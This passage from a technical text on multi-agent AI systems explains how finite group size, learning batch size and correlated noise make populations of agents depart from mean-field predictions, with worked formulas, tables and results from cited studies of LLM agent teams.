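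Random drift also weakens one of the paper's main findings, that cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations with equal starting numbers. Cooperative and neutral strategies often behaved almost identically toward each other, so once the aggressive agents were gone, chance largely decided which remained. With Claude's original strategies, cooperation and neutrality each won 49 per cent of the runs. Cooperation's lead over neutrality was larger than the sampling error of 500 runs in only three of the ten combinations. The low rate of aggressive takeovers is stronger evidence than cooperation's lead over neutrality.

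Zúñiga Bolívar also tested errors by reversing each move with probability 10 per cent. From equal starting numbers, the errors made aggressive takeovers more common for all twelve combinations. With eight aggressive agents at the start, aggressive agents took over 52 to 77 per cent of the time. Only two results, 73 and 77 per cent, both for Gemini 2.5 Flash, were clearly above the 67 per cent expected by chance. An analyst who ignored the starting shares could conclude that errors made aggression the better strategy for nearly every model.

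More runs would make these percentages more precise but would not show how much they depend on the particular strategies. Each model wrote only one set of strategies per prompt, and another set might have different payoffs. The agents were also fixed programs, so the study cannot show how live models would respond to losing or to a change in group size. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the results appear to conflict with experiments by Willis and colleagues on hundreds of agents, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group, and leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains the difference. Since the strategies already exist as code, rerunning them with 120 agents would test the effect of population size without new calls to a language model.

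## Estimating how long a group stays where the model puts it

A deterministic model never leaves a stable state once it is there, because the average motion nearby points back toward that state. Agents in a finite group sometimes go against this average, and given enough time, enough of these choices will occur in quick succession to move the group out of the state. In the hawk-dove game of the previous section, ten copying agents with w = 1 that start as half hawks and half doves lose one of the two strategies after an average of about 31 comparisons per agent. A hundred agents keep both for tens of billions of comparisons per agent. An analyst therefore needs to compare the expected lifetime of a state with the length of the deployment.

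### The barrier between two majorities

For majority followers with a fitted β of 1.5, the mean-field equation has two stable states, with 93 per cent of the group on A or 93 per cent on B. Suppose 40 of 50 such agents hold A. The next update moves an agent from A to B with probability 0.113 and from B to A with probability 0.172. A step toward an even split is therefore about two-thirds as likely as a step away from it, and the group needs many steps to get there. The probabilities of these steps multiply, and the number of steps is proportional to N, so the waiting time for a reversal grows exponentially with N.

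De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, the revised version of their study of majority followers, give the two probabilities for any lead m:

- the chance of one more A is R(m) = ½(1 − m)·P(m);
- the chance of one fewer is L(m) = ½(1 + m)·[1 − P(m)].

With the S-shaped response function, the logarithm of their ratio is

ln(R/L) = 2βm − ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)].

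Each step changes m by 2/N, so there are N/2 steps per unit of m. Adding up the logarithms between the even split and the resting lead m* gives N times the *barrier*, where

barrier = ½∫ ln(R/L) dm = −½[βm*² + ln(1 − m*²)],

and the integral runs from 0 to m*. At β = 1.5, m* is 0.859 and the barrier is 0.115. The exponential factor exp(N × barrier) is then 3 for 10 agents, about 320 for 50 and about 10 billion for 200.

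These factors are multipliers, not times. To get a time, the analyst has to multiply them by a prefactor, which depends on how fast the agents move near the resting point and near the even split. Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, proved for the equivalent model of a magnet that the prefactor is of order 1/(β − 1) rounds. That would be 2 rounds at β = 1.5, but "of order" leaves the constant open. The standard formula for escape over a barrier supplies it:

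prefactor = 2π/√{(β − 1)(1 − m*²)[1 − β(1 − m*²)]}.

This gives 22 rounds at β = 1.5. The predicted time for ten agents to move from one resting majority to the other is therefore 70 rounds, and exact calculation gives 73.

| Agents | Exponential factor | Average reversal time | At one update per agent per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 73 rounds | just over an hour |
| 50 | 320 | 7,000 rounds | 5 days |
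| 100 | 100,000 | 2.2 million rounds | 4 years |
| 200 | 10 billion | 230 billion rounds | 430,000 years |

If the measured response function doesn't have this shape, the analyst can still sum ln(R/L) numerically. The analyst can then get the prefactor by simulating ten or twenty agents with the measured responses, since reversals are frequent in groups that small.

The largest source of error is usually β, because it appears in the exponent. In the earlier example, 400 answers spread over four splits left a margin of about ±0.3 on β. For 50 agents, the reversal time is roughly 100 rounds if β = 1.2 and about 3 million if β = 1.8. An analyst who needs to know whether 50 agents will keep their majority for a month therefore has to measure β much more precisely than ±0.3. When β is within about 1/√N of 1, there is no clear majority to reverse, and Ding and colleagues show that the reversal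 time no longer grows exponentially with N.

### Comparing the reversal time with the length of the run

In a deployment of 1,000 rounds with β = 1.5, ten agents will reverse their majority about 14 times. Fifty agents have about a 13 per cent chance of reversing at least once, and 200 agents have a chance of about 4 in a billion. When the run is much shorter than the reversal time, the chance of a reversal is roughly the run length divided by the reversal time, and the analyst can treat the majority as permanent if that chance is acceptable. When the run is many times longer than the reversal time, the starting majority hardly matters, and the analyst should use the long-run share of time the group spends in each state. For runs in between, it is safest to simulate the group for the planned number of rounds.

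Skipping this comparison can lead to either of two errors. The first is to call a small group's state permanent. A developer who spends half an hour watching ten agents agree on a safe procedure, at one update per minute, has watched for less than half the average reversal time.

The other mistake is to expect a large group to reach its long-run state, a problem already familiar from stochastic stability in the stag hunt. Suppose the agents lean slightly toward A, picking it 51.5 per cent of the time at an even split. The barrier to leaving A is then higher than the barrier to leaving B. Fifty agents stay with B for about 2,000 rounds on average and with A for about 27,000, so they spend about 93 per cent of a very long run on A. For 200 agents, the long-run odds in favour of A are about 30,000 to 1, but if they start with a majority for B, they keep it for more than a billion rounds on average.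 A test of fifty agents could be falsely reassuring, because it would show the group abandoning B on its own.

Ordinary convergence checks won't reveal a second stable state. Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, proved that a group of N agents confined to one side of the even split settles into its usual fluctuations within a number of rounds proportional to ln N. A group of 200 agents therefore looks settled almost at once, whichever side it is on. To detect the other stable state, the analyst has to start some runs from the opposite majority.

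Run length can also determine what an experiment finds. De Marzo and colleagues gave 150 agents based on Llama 3 70B ten rounds to agree, and split the group by opinion if the agents failed. They repeated this with each new group until it had stayed together twice in a row. The large group broke up into small ones, including one of 25 that quickly became unanimous. Such an experiment measures cohesion over ten rounds. The fifty agents with β = 1.5 usually fail to become unanimous in that time, but would usually succeed if given a hundred rounds.

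A group can converge slowly even without a barrier. In the naming game of De Nobili and colleagues, 150 copies of Phi-3 at a temperature of 0.05 accepted a word already on their list about 75 per cent of the time and almost never accepted a new one. For two competing words, these rates satisfy the mean-field condition for consensus. Yet the group had about seven words in use after 90,000 messages and had not reached consensus when the simulation ended at 175,000. The agents had accumulated more than 30 words each and were slow to clear them. At a temperature of 2, agents never held more than about four words on average, and their lists shrank to about one word within some 10,000 messages.

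### Swings that chance keeps going

The opposite failure occurs when the equation predicts a steady mixture but the group keeps oscillating. McKane and Newman (2005), in *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity*, explained the mechanism with a simulated population of predators and prey. Predators multiply when prey are plentiful, then run short of food and decline, which lets the prey recover. In the deterministic equations, each swing is smaller than the last and both populations settle. In a finite population, the swings continue:

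1. Chance births and deaths push the numbers away from their balance.
2. Predators respond to the supply of prey with a delay, so the numbers overshoot the balance on their way back, like a pendulum.
3. New chance events arrive before the swing has died out.
4. These events have no rhythm of their own, but the population responds most strongly to the part of the noise that matches its natural period. The swings therefore keep roughly that period.

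As with any random fluctuation, the size of the swings relative to the population is proportional to 1/√N, but resonance can make them many times larger. The amplification depends on the damping, and the swings are about twice as large if a disturbance takes four times as long to die out. In McKane and Newman's example, the random fluctuations in predator numbers have about 14 times as much power near the natural period as at very long periods. A single run with N = 3,200 showed large, persistent cycles, although the equation predicted constant numbers.

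The same thing can happen to cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* analyses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat, and occasionally switch strategy at random. Defectors do well among unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat does well against defectors, and unconditional cooperators can then return because tit-for-tat carries a small payoff penalty. For some penalties and switching rates, the deterministic equation predicts that the strategies' shares spiral in to a fixed mixture. The paper found lasting swings under all four update rules it tested, including the copying rule used here, and estimates that they can remain as large as the average shares in populations of up to about 10,000. An observer who watches for much less than one cycle may see only the cooperative phase and conclude that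 cooperation is stable.

In *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, Galla (2009) simulated two learners playing rock-paper-scissors, each of which updated its strategy after seeing a batch of the other's moves. With infinitely large batches and enough forgetting of old results, the learners settled on playing each move a third of the time. With batches of ten, their strategies kept cycling. The noise came from the small sample of moves, so it can be reduced by having each learner observe more moves between updates, as well as by adding agents.

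Some oscillations in groups of language models have causes other than chance. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, simulated commuters choosing routes. When language models made the whole decision, traffic remained unstable and did not reliably approach the equilibrium in which nobody gains by switching. Random sampling may have contributed, but so may overreaction, in which many agents move at once to the previous day's fastest route. Overreaction would persist even in an infinite population. In a naming game, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* found two word pairs for which large Llama populations kept a changing mixture of words. The paper's mean-field equation also predicted this, so chance is not needed to explain it. Quadrupling the number of agents while keeping their responses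 the same is one way to distinguish the causes. Swings driven by chance should shrink by about half, while those the equation predicts should stay about the same size.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the loss of strategies

Rock-paper-scissors is a harder case for the deterministic model because nothing pulls the group back. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied a population in which A replaces B, B replaces C and C replaces A whenever they meet. If a, b and c are the three shares, then

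da/dt = a(b − c), db/dt = b(c − a), dc/dt = c(a − b).

The product abc never changes under these equations, so a population that starts with all three types keeps all three. It repeats the same cycle forever unless the three shares are equal. If chance moves the population onto a wider cycle, it stays there until chance moves it again. A finite population therefore drifts from cycle to cycle until a type dies out.

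With one meeting per agent in each round, the first type disappears after about 0.62N rounds on average, starting from equal shares. Reichenbach and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the chance that this has happened by round t:

1 − (1 + s)·exp(−s), with s ≈ 3.2t/N.

For 100 agents, the chance is about 4 per cent after 10 rounds and 83 per cent after 100. For 1,000 agents, it takes 100 rounds to reach 4 per cent and 1,000 rounds to reach 83 per cent. When Reichenbach and colleagues plotted simulations of 100, 200 and 500 agents against t/N, the results all fell on one curve. As with copying between equally good methods, the equation is reliable only while t is much smaller than N.

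Once one type disappears, one of the remaining two always beats the other. If rock disappears, scissors eliminate paper, so the winner is the type that the lost one used to defeat. A designer who relies on three strategies to keep one another in check could therefore lose one and be left with only the strategy it kept in check. For other games with three strategies, *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2007) shows how to compute each strategy's chance of being the last one left by solving a set of linear equations. A group of 50 requires 1,176 equations, which a laptop can solve almost instantly.

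Among majority followers, ordinary fluctuations stay small because each step shrinks them, whereas in rock-paper-scissors they build up until a strategy is lost. Itkin bounds the total error of a deterministic model in terms of its largest error in a single step, ε. If the model multiplies any gap between two nearby states by a factor λ below 1 at each step, the total error stays below ε/(1 − λ) however long the run. If gaps neither shrink nor grow, the errors can add up to ε times the number of steps. Even with the first bound, a majority is not permanent, because a long enough run will eventually contain errors larger than the assumed ε.

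Occasional random choices restore some pull. Suppose each agent abandons its strategy at rate μ per round and picks one of the three at random. The equation now spirals in to equal shares, but chance keeps the cycle going, as it did for predators and prey. When the swings are small, the standard deviation of each share is about

1/(3√(μN)).

With μ = 0.02 and 1,000 agents, that is 7.5 percentage points, five times as much as for 1,000 agents that choose independently at random. A cycle takes about 11 rounds. For 50 agents, the formula gives 33 points, as large as the average share. The swings are no longer small, and strategies will repeatedly die out and return only when an agent happens to pick them. A language model's occasional use of unused strategies therefore preserves variety much better in a large group than in a small one.

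### What to look for in the logs

Averaging over runs can hide all three failures, because runs reverse at different times, swing out of step and lose different strategies. McKane and Newman's average over 500 runs was almost indistinguishable from the deterministic solution, although a typical single run showed large cycles. The analyst therefore has to compute a statistic for each run before averaging.

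| Failure | In a single run | In the average over runs | Statistic to compute for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of a majority | Long quiet stretches, then a rapid change to the other option | The lead fades gradually toward zero | Size of the lead whatever its direction, and time between reversals |
| Swings kept going by chance | Repeated rises and falls with a fairly regular period | Shares settle and stay flat | Power spectrum, or correlation between the share now and some rounds later |
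| Loss of a strategy | One count falls to zero and stays there | With symmetric strategies, shares stay near one-third | Number of strategies still in use |

A log with no reversals is weak evidence that a majority will last. Reversals in a settled group come at nearly random times, so the expected wait for the next one stays about the same however long the group has been settled. If a group runs for 1,000 rounds without a reversal, the analyst can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the average time to a reversal exceeds about 330 rounds. Ten such runs raise that lower bound to about 3,300. To support a claim about a deployment of a million rounds, the analyst needs the barrier calculation as well as the logs.

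## Checking agents that plan or learn

The agents in the previous sections react to what others have just done. A planning agent instead chooses its actions several steps ahead, so it needs a forecast of how the others will behave. A learning agent changes its behaviour as it receives rewards. Researchers have deterministic models for both, and small groups can deviate from the predictions of either kind. A model of learning can also fail in a group of any size if each agent learns from too few interactions.

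### Planning against a forecast

In a *mean-field game*, each agent relies on a forecast of what the rest of the population will do and assumes that its own choices cannot change that forecast. Suppose that agents send their work to one of two servers, one twice as fast as the other. If a share x of the agents uses the fast server, the delay is x/2 there and 1 − x on the slow one. An agent that expects x to be 2/3 expects a delay of 1/3 on either server, so choosing the fast one with probability 2/3 is as good as any other choice. If every agent does this, a very large population behaves as forecast. In any solution of a mean-field game, the policy is a best reply to the forecast, and the forecast comes true when everyone follows the policy.

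The analyst then gives this policy to N real agents. *Exploitability* is the most that one agent could gain, on average, by changing its policy while the other N − 1 keep theirs. With four agents, an agent that picks the fast server shares it with two of the other three on average, so its expected delay is 0.375. On the slow server it is 0.5. An agent that follows the policy has an expected delay of 0.417, and always picking the fast server would reduce this by 0.042, which is the exploitability. For N agents it is 1/(6N). The gain exists because each agent adds to the load on the server it picks, and the forecast leaves out that added load.

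The forecast can be inaccurate even when exploitability is low. About 20 per cent of the time, all four agents pick the fast server at once, although the forecast puts a third of them on the slow one. An analyst who wants to know whether a server will overload needs the distribution of loads as well as the exploitability.

### How errors grow with the planning horizon

The server game lasts one step. In longer games, an early departure from the forecast can change what everyone does next. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out how much this matters for agents that plan H steps ahead. They assume that

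- there are finitely many states and actions, and all agents face the same rules;
- an agent's rewards and movements depend on how many others are in each state, but not on which ones;
- rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and a small change in the population changes rewards and movements by at most a proportionate amount.

Let the *growth factor*, L, be the most by which one step can multiply the gap between two populations that follow the same policy. Exploitability is then at most of order

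H²(1 − L^H)/((1 − L)√N),

or H³/√N if L = 1. For a fixed horizon, quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound.

The fraction with L comes from adding up errors, as in Itkin's bound in the previous section. Here each step adds a new sampling error of order 1/√N, and L can be above 1. With L = 2, the total error after ten steps can be more than 2,000 times the sampling error of a single step.

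The constants also matter. Suppose that there are two states, that agents move between them regardless of the crowd, and that each agent's reward is the share of agents in the other state. Even in this mild case, where L = 1, the explicit bound for ten steps guarantees an exploitability below 1 only when there are tens of thousands of agents. An exploitability of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible total reward. Like Kara and Martins's theorem, the bound helps show what drives the error, but it is far too loose to guarantee a small error in a group of fifty agents.

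Exponential growth for L above 1 can occur in actual games, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. Yardim and colleagues constructed a game with six states and two actions in which exploitability is at least proportional to H unless N is at least of order 2^H. Up to constants, that is about a thousand agents for 10 steps and a million for 20. Since the total reward cannot exceed H, an agent in a smaller group gives up at least a fixed fraction of the reward it could earn, however long the game.

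In this game, each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability, and every two steps all agents move to a side again, with more going to the larger side. Suppose a departure from an even split grows fivefold each round until everyone is on one side. The deterministic forecast is a permanent even split. A group of 100 typically starts about five points away from it, so the larger side grows from 55 to 75 to 100 per cent. A group of 10,000 typically starts half a point away, so the larger side grows from 50.5 to 52.5 to 62.5 to 100 per cent, and the forecast fails only one round later than it does for 100 agents.

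Each agent also chooses between actions A and B. When the population is evenly split, both actions give the same reward, and the mean-field solution is to pick at random. Once everyone is on the same side, A gives a higher reward in every round, so the gain from always choosing A grows in proportion to the horizon H. Yardim and colleagues note that a different fixed policy does well in the N-player game, with an exploitability per step of only about (log N)/H for long horizons, but an analyst who plans with the infinite population won't find it.

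Many deployments have no fixed end. The usual model for these assumes that the population has settled and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.99, agents look about 100 steps ahead. For this case, Yardim and colleagues constructed a similar game in which exploitability is at least proportional to N^(−log₂(1/γ)). Doubling N multiplies this lower bound by γ, so with γ = 0.99 the bound falls by 1 per cent, whereas an error of order 1/√N would fall by 29 per cent. Going from a thousand agents to a million would lower the bound by only about 10 per cent.

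### Games in which errors do not grow

These are worst cases that many games avoid. If L is at most 1, the dynamics are *non-expansive*, meaning that one step never widens the gap between two populations. Yardim and colleagues prove that exploitability in the settled game is then at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N). The simplest way to meet this condition is for the crowd to affect agents' rewards but not how they move between states. Agents that follow a fixed schedule of jobs and only wait longer when a server is busy would meet it, but agents that switch jobs because others have switched might not.

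Even the favourable bound can be uninformative when agents look far ahead. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. Ignoring constants, the bound stays above that maximum reward until N passes 100 million.

Newer results also depend on limited feedback. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) proves that exploitability is at most C/√N, for a constant C, in populations where only some agents act at a time. If the agents that are not acting stay where they are, any number may act at once, but the bound does not apply if an acting agent's movements depend too strongly on the population. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) has a bound that grows only as H², but it assumes that the accumulated amplification stays below a fixed limit. An analyst should check that the deployment meets the relevant condition before citing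 either rate.

Adding agents does not correct a poor solution of the mean-field game. If the policy has an exploitability of δ in the infinite population, Yardim and colleagues' bound gains a term of 2δ that does not shrink as N grows. They also prove that solving a mean-field game can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general N-player game, even when the horizon is two steps and the crowd does not affect how agents move. For a group of ten, the infinite-population model may therefore save no work.

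In some deployments a single operator chooses the policy for all agents, so no agent can deviate. The relevant error is then the difference between predicted and actual performance. Carmona and Laurière (2026) survey this case, called mean-field control, in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*. They cite a theorem that gives an error of order 1/√N when there are finitely many states and actions and other conditions hold, including that there are no shared shocks (discussed in the next section).

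Carmona and Laurière also note that the rate depends on what the analyst wants to predict. The average of one fixed quantity, such as the share of busy agents, can have an error of order 1/√N while the error in the full distribution of agents' states shrinks more slowly, which matters when each state has many dimensions. They recommend mean-field methods for very large populations of interchangeable agents that affect one another only through aggregates. For a few agents with different roles or strong pairwise ties, they favour modelling each agent separately. That approach suits most small teams of AI agents better.

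### Learning from small samples

In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward each action will bring. After taking an action, it moves that action's Q-value part of the way toward the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of its best next action. It usually picks the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes tries another at random.

The usual deterministic model replaces the reward in each update with its average over everything the other agents might do. This average is exact only if all agents keep their behaviour fixed while the learner collects infinitely many interactions before each update. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) compares this limit to the infinite population behind the replicator equation, and notes that small batches of interactions are probably more realistic for human players.

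The *batch size*, B, is the number of interactions between updates. An average of B independent rewards has a random error proportional to 1/√B, and this error passes into the Q-values. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives this noise term for Q-learning and compares it with the 1/√N noise of finite populations. A stag hunt illustrates the effect of this noise. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 2. Each learner picks its less favoured action 5 per cent of the time and moves its estimates a tenth of the way toward each new result.

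Suppose for simplicity that learners care only about the immediate payoff. If both favour defection, defecting earns 1.05 on average and cooperating 0.2, so the deterministic model predicts that they will defect forever. But if B = 1, a learner that tries cooperating at the same time as its partner earns 4, which raises its estimate for cooperation from 0.2 to 0.58. A second success on its next try raises the estimate to 0.92, and a third raises it to 1.23, which makes cooperation look better than defection. The chance of three successes in a row is only 1 in 8,000, but a learner that runs for long enough will make many thousands of tries.

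With B = 1,000, each update averages the payoffs from about 50 tries of cooperation. This average has an expected value of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The learner would switch from defection to cooperation only if the average exceeded 1.05, about seven standard deviations above its expected value, so the learner practically never switches.

Geng and colleagues simulated this game with learners that also valued future rewards. Starting from defection, learners with small batches soon moved to cooperation, while those with large batches kept defecting. The paper's formula implies that the time to leave defection grows exponentially with B. For these payoffs, adding ten interactions per batch multiplies that time by about 100, if batches are large enough to include several tries of each action. Leaving cooperation takes far longer at the same batch size, so learners that switch often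 enough eventually cooperate most of the time.

In the stag hunt among copying agents, chance also favoured the risk-dominant option in the long run, but noise in copying and noise in learning can lead to different outcomes. If a defector instead earns 3 against a cooperator and 2 against another defector, defection becomes risk-dominant, and a large group of copiers would spend most of a very long run defecting. By the formula of Geng and colleagues, learners that rarely explore would still spend most of their time cooperating. Cooperation pays either 4 or 0, so defectors' estimates of it are very noisy, whereas cooperators' estimates of defection vary much less. An analyst therefore cannot replace N with B in a takeover formula.

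The formula assumes that the learner plays against a copy of itself, which makes it easier to leave defection because both sides switch at once. Two separate learners would have to switch at nearly the same time. The exponential dependence on B is therefore a better guide to real pairs than the exact times.

### Two learners in a repeated game

Chance can also help two separate learners cooperate. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each learner remembers the previous round. In the only stable outcome that supports lasting cooperation, both learners cooperate if they made the same choice in the last round and defect otherwise, which lets them recover from occasional mistakes.

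The deterministic model reached this outcome from at most 40 to 50 per cent of random starting values. More than 80 per cent of runs reached it in simulations with batches of 2,048 and 4,096 interactions. The batch simulations used a learning rate above the range in which the deterministic model did best, so the difference in settings probably does not explain the improvement.

There are two agents throughout, and the simulation differs from the deterministic model only in batch size. Larger batches would eventually make the model more accurate, but adding agents would not by itself, because each learner could still base every update on the same small number of interactions. More agents help only if each learner then averages over more partners before it updates. In a public goods game with 105 agents in groups of three, Geng and colleagues varied the number of groups each agent belonged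 to while keeping the number of agents fixed. Agents in fewer groups, which therefore had smaller samples, reached cooperation sooner.

In the stag hunt, larger batches make the deterministic model's prediction more accurate by keeping the learners at defection, which is a worse outcome than cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent effect of batch size across their settings, although batches of 3,000 to 5,000 often led to high cooperation quickly. In one of their examples, learning from each interaction separately also led to cooperation but took about ten times as many steps. These learners are small tables of numbers, so the results establish the mechanism but not the batch size at which agents based on language models would behave this way.

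Learners can differ from a deterministic model for reasons other than noise. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the action the agent has just taken, but common deterministic models update the values of all actions at once. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) compares such models with two ordinary Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. The models predicted that the learners would settle within a few hundred steps, each cooperating about 23 per cent of the time. In one run, the learners instead appeared to cooperate stably for about two million steps and then began to oscillate without end.

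Goll and colleagues corrected the equation by weighting each action's update by how often the agent takes that action. An agent that rarely cooperates rarely updates its estimate of cooperation, so the estimate lags behind changes in the other agent's behaviour. The new model reproduces both the long cooperative phase and the oscillations without randomness, so adding noise to the old equation would have been the wrong fix.

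### Testing a planned deployment

An analyst should first estimate whether errors shrink or grow from one step to the next. With a measured response function or a simulator, the analyst can shift the population one percentage point from the forecast, run the average dynamics for one step, and divide the new gap from the forecast by the old one. The analyst should measure this local growth factor at several points along the forecast because it can vary a great deal. For majority followers with β = 1.5 that all update at once, it is 1.5 at an even split but 0.39 at the resting majority. If agents revise their plans when they see the actual population, the simulation has to include those revisions because they may correct an error or amplify it.

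The growth factor and the number of agents, N, then limit how far ahead the forecast is useful. If about half the group holds each option and every agent chooses independently at each step, sampling adds an error of about 0.5/√N per step. The table gives the number of steps after which the standard deviation of the total error exceeds ten percentage points, assuming the starting split is also random.

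| Growth factor per step | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never | never |
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

With a growth factor of 1, ten times as many agents make the forecast useful for ten times as long. With a factor of 2, they add only two steps. Where errors grow, it is therefore more effective to shorten the horizon, for example by giving agents fresh information and a new forecast every few steps, than to add agents. (The "never" in the first row refers to typical errors, not to rare large ones.)

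The last check is a simulation with the actual N, run for the full length of the deployment. To estimate exploitability, the analyst replaces one agent's policy with the best alternative found by search or training and measures how much its average reward rises. The increase is only a lower limit on exploitability, because a better alternative may exist. For learners, the simulation should use the real update rule and batch size, and start from both cooperation and defection. If it disagrees with the deterministic model, the analyst can increase the batch size with N fixed, then increase N with the batch size fixed. If the disagreement disappears only when the batch size increases, the learners' samples were too small. If it remains after both changes, the deterministic equation may be wrong.

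## Counting how many agents are independent

The formulas so far assume that the agents' random deviations are independent. A thousand such agents are predictable as a group because most of their deviations cancel. If something pushes them all the same way at once, the deviations add up, and the group can be as unpredictable as a small one.

### The effective number of agents

Suppose that each of N agents picks option A with probability p. One agent's choice, counted as 1 for A and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1−p). Let r be the correlation between any two agents' deviations from p, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always deviate together. Each pair then has covariance r·p(1−p). The variance of A's share is the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, divided by N²:

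variance of the share = [p(1−p)/N]·[1 + (N−1)r].

For independent agents the variance would be p(1−p) divided by their number. The *effective number of agents* is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N−1)r).

| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

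N_eff never exceeds 1/r, however many agents there are. With a correlation of r = 0.1, a thousand agents fluctuate about as much as ten independent ones, so at p = 0.5 the standard deviation of A's share is 16 percentage points instead of 1.6. This correlation is hard to notice in any one pair, because the two agents make the same choice 55 per cent of the time instead of 50.

A modest shared influence is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.1. Suppose all agents read the same summary of the situation, and its wording raises everyone's probability of picking A to 66 per cent in half the rounds and lowers it to 34 per cent in the other half. The correlation is the variance of this shared probability divided by p(1−p), which is 0.16²/0.25, or about 0.1.

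If the shared disturbance changes every round, N_eff can replace N as a first estimate in the random term added to a deterministic equation. This substitution changes reversal times the most, because they grow exponentially with N. With r = 0.1, it divides the exponent for 200 agents by about 20.

N_eff matches only the variance, so it can misstate the chance of extreme outcomes. Suppose agents consult a database and then each pick A 90 per cent of the time, but the database fails in 5 per cent of rounds and they all pick B. The correlation between agents' choices is 0.31, so a thousand agents have an effective number of about three. Three independent agents with the same average behaviour would all pick B in 0.3 per cent of rounds, but the thousand do so in 5 per cent. An analyst who knows of a possible shared failure should simulate it directly.

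### Shared tendencies and shared noise

Copies of one language model have the same tendencies, but this does not by itself make r positive. If a hundred copies receive the same prompt and each samples its own answer, they all have the same p, and their deviations from it are independent. The deterministic model already includes p, so 100 is the right count to use.

An analyst can easily miss this by pooling different situations. Suppose the copies pick A with probability 0.9 on half of all questions and 0.1 on the other half. Across all questions, any two copies' answers have a correlation of 0.64, which would give a hundred copies an effective number of less than two. Yet on any one question, the share picking A is within about 6 percentage points of 90 or 10 per cent in most runs. The pooled correlation is useful instead for predicting how much a majority vote gains from more agents. If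 most copies get a question wrong, adding copies only makes a wrong majority more likely.

Agents share noise when one chance event affects many of them. They may receive the same randomly ordered list, read the same feed, or depend on the same tool. Carmona and Laurière note that common randomness can keep a population correlated no matter how many agents it has, even in the infinite-population limit.

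Agents also become correlated by reading one another's answers. The response function already describes this influence, so counting it again in r would exaggerate the noise. The analyst should measure r over a single round, before agents can react to one another, and repeat that round from the same starting state with fresh feeds and tool calls each time. If a hundred agents with p = 0.5 were independent, their share would have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the standard deviation across repetitions is 15 points, the variance is nine times what it would be for independent agents, so N_eff is 100/9, or about 11, and r is 0.08. Fifty repetitions are enough to estimate the variance to within about 40 per cent.

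### The Ringelmann effect in teams of language models

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the effective size of teams of up to 30 agents. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's 1913 data on people pulling a rope, in which output per person fell as the group grew. The agents, mostly small open models, answered each question alone and then revised their answers twice. In debates, they saw their peers' answers. In the two control conditions, they saw either only their own previous answer or answers to unrelated questions.

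The main measure was the diversity of the final answers, 2^H, where H is their entropy in bits. It equals 1 if all agents agree and N if all give different answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna converted it to a correlation with the formula for N_eff and let that correlation change with team size, as r = c·N^(−b). (They write β for the exponent b.) This gives

N_eff/N = 1/(1 + c(N−1)N^(−b)).

The parameter c sets the level of redundancy, and b sets how fast redundancy falls as the team grows. If b = 0, the effective size never exceeds 1/c. If b is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but only as N^b/c. If b is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

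The table shows the measured effective size of 30-agent teams. All the agents were copies of Qwen2.5 7B except in the last row, where the team combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models.

| Condition | MMLU-Hard (multiple choice) | GPQA (multiple choice) | GSM-Hard (free-form arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.79 |
| Own previous answer | 1.21 | 1.29 | 6.10 |
| Unrelated answers | 1.37 | 1.76 | 6.44 |
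| Debate, three model families | 1.34 | 1.27 | 2.25 |

In debates b was close to 0 on all three tests, so adding agents contributed almost no new answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the ceiling with a model of conformity. If each peer with the most common answer wins over a dissenter with probability a, then a fraction (1−a)^(kt) of the disagreement remains after t rounds in which dissenters see k such peers. This fraction does not depend on team size. Under the model, seeing two peers in each of two rounds has the same effect as seeing four peers in one round. This held approximately in the experiments, though less well for single rounds.

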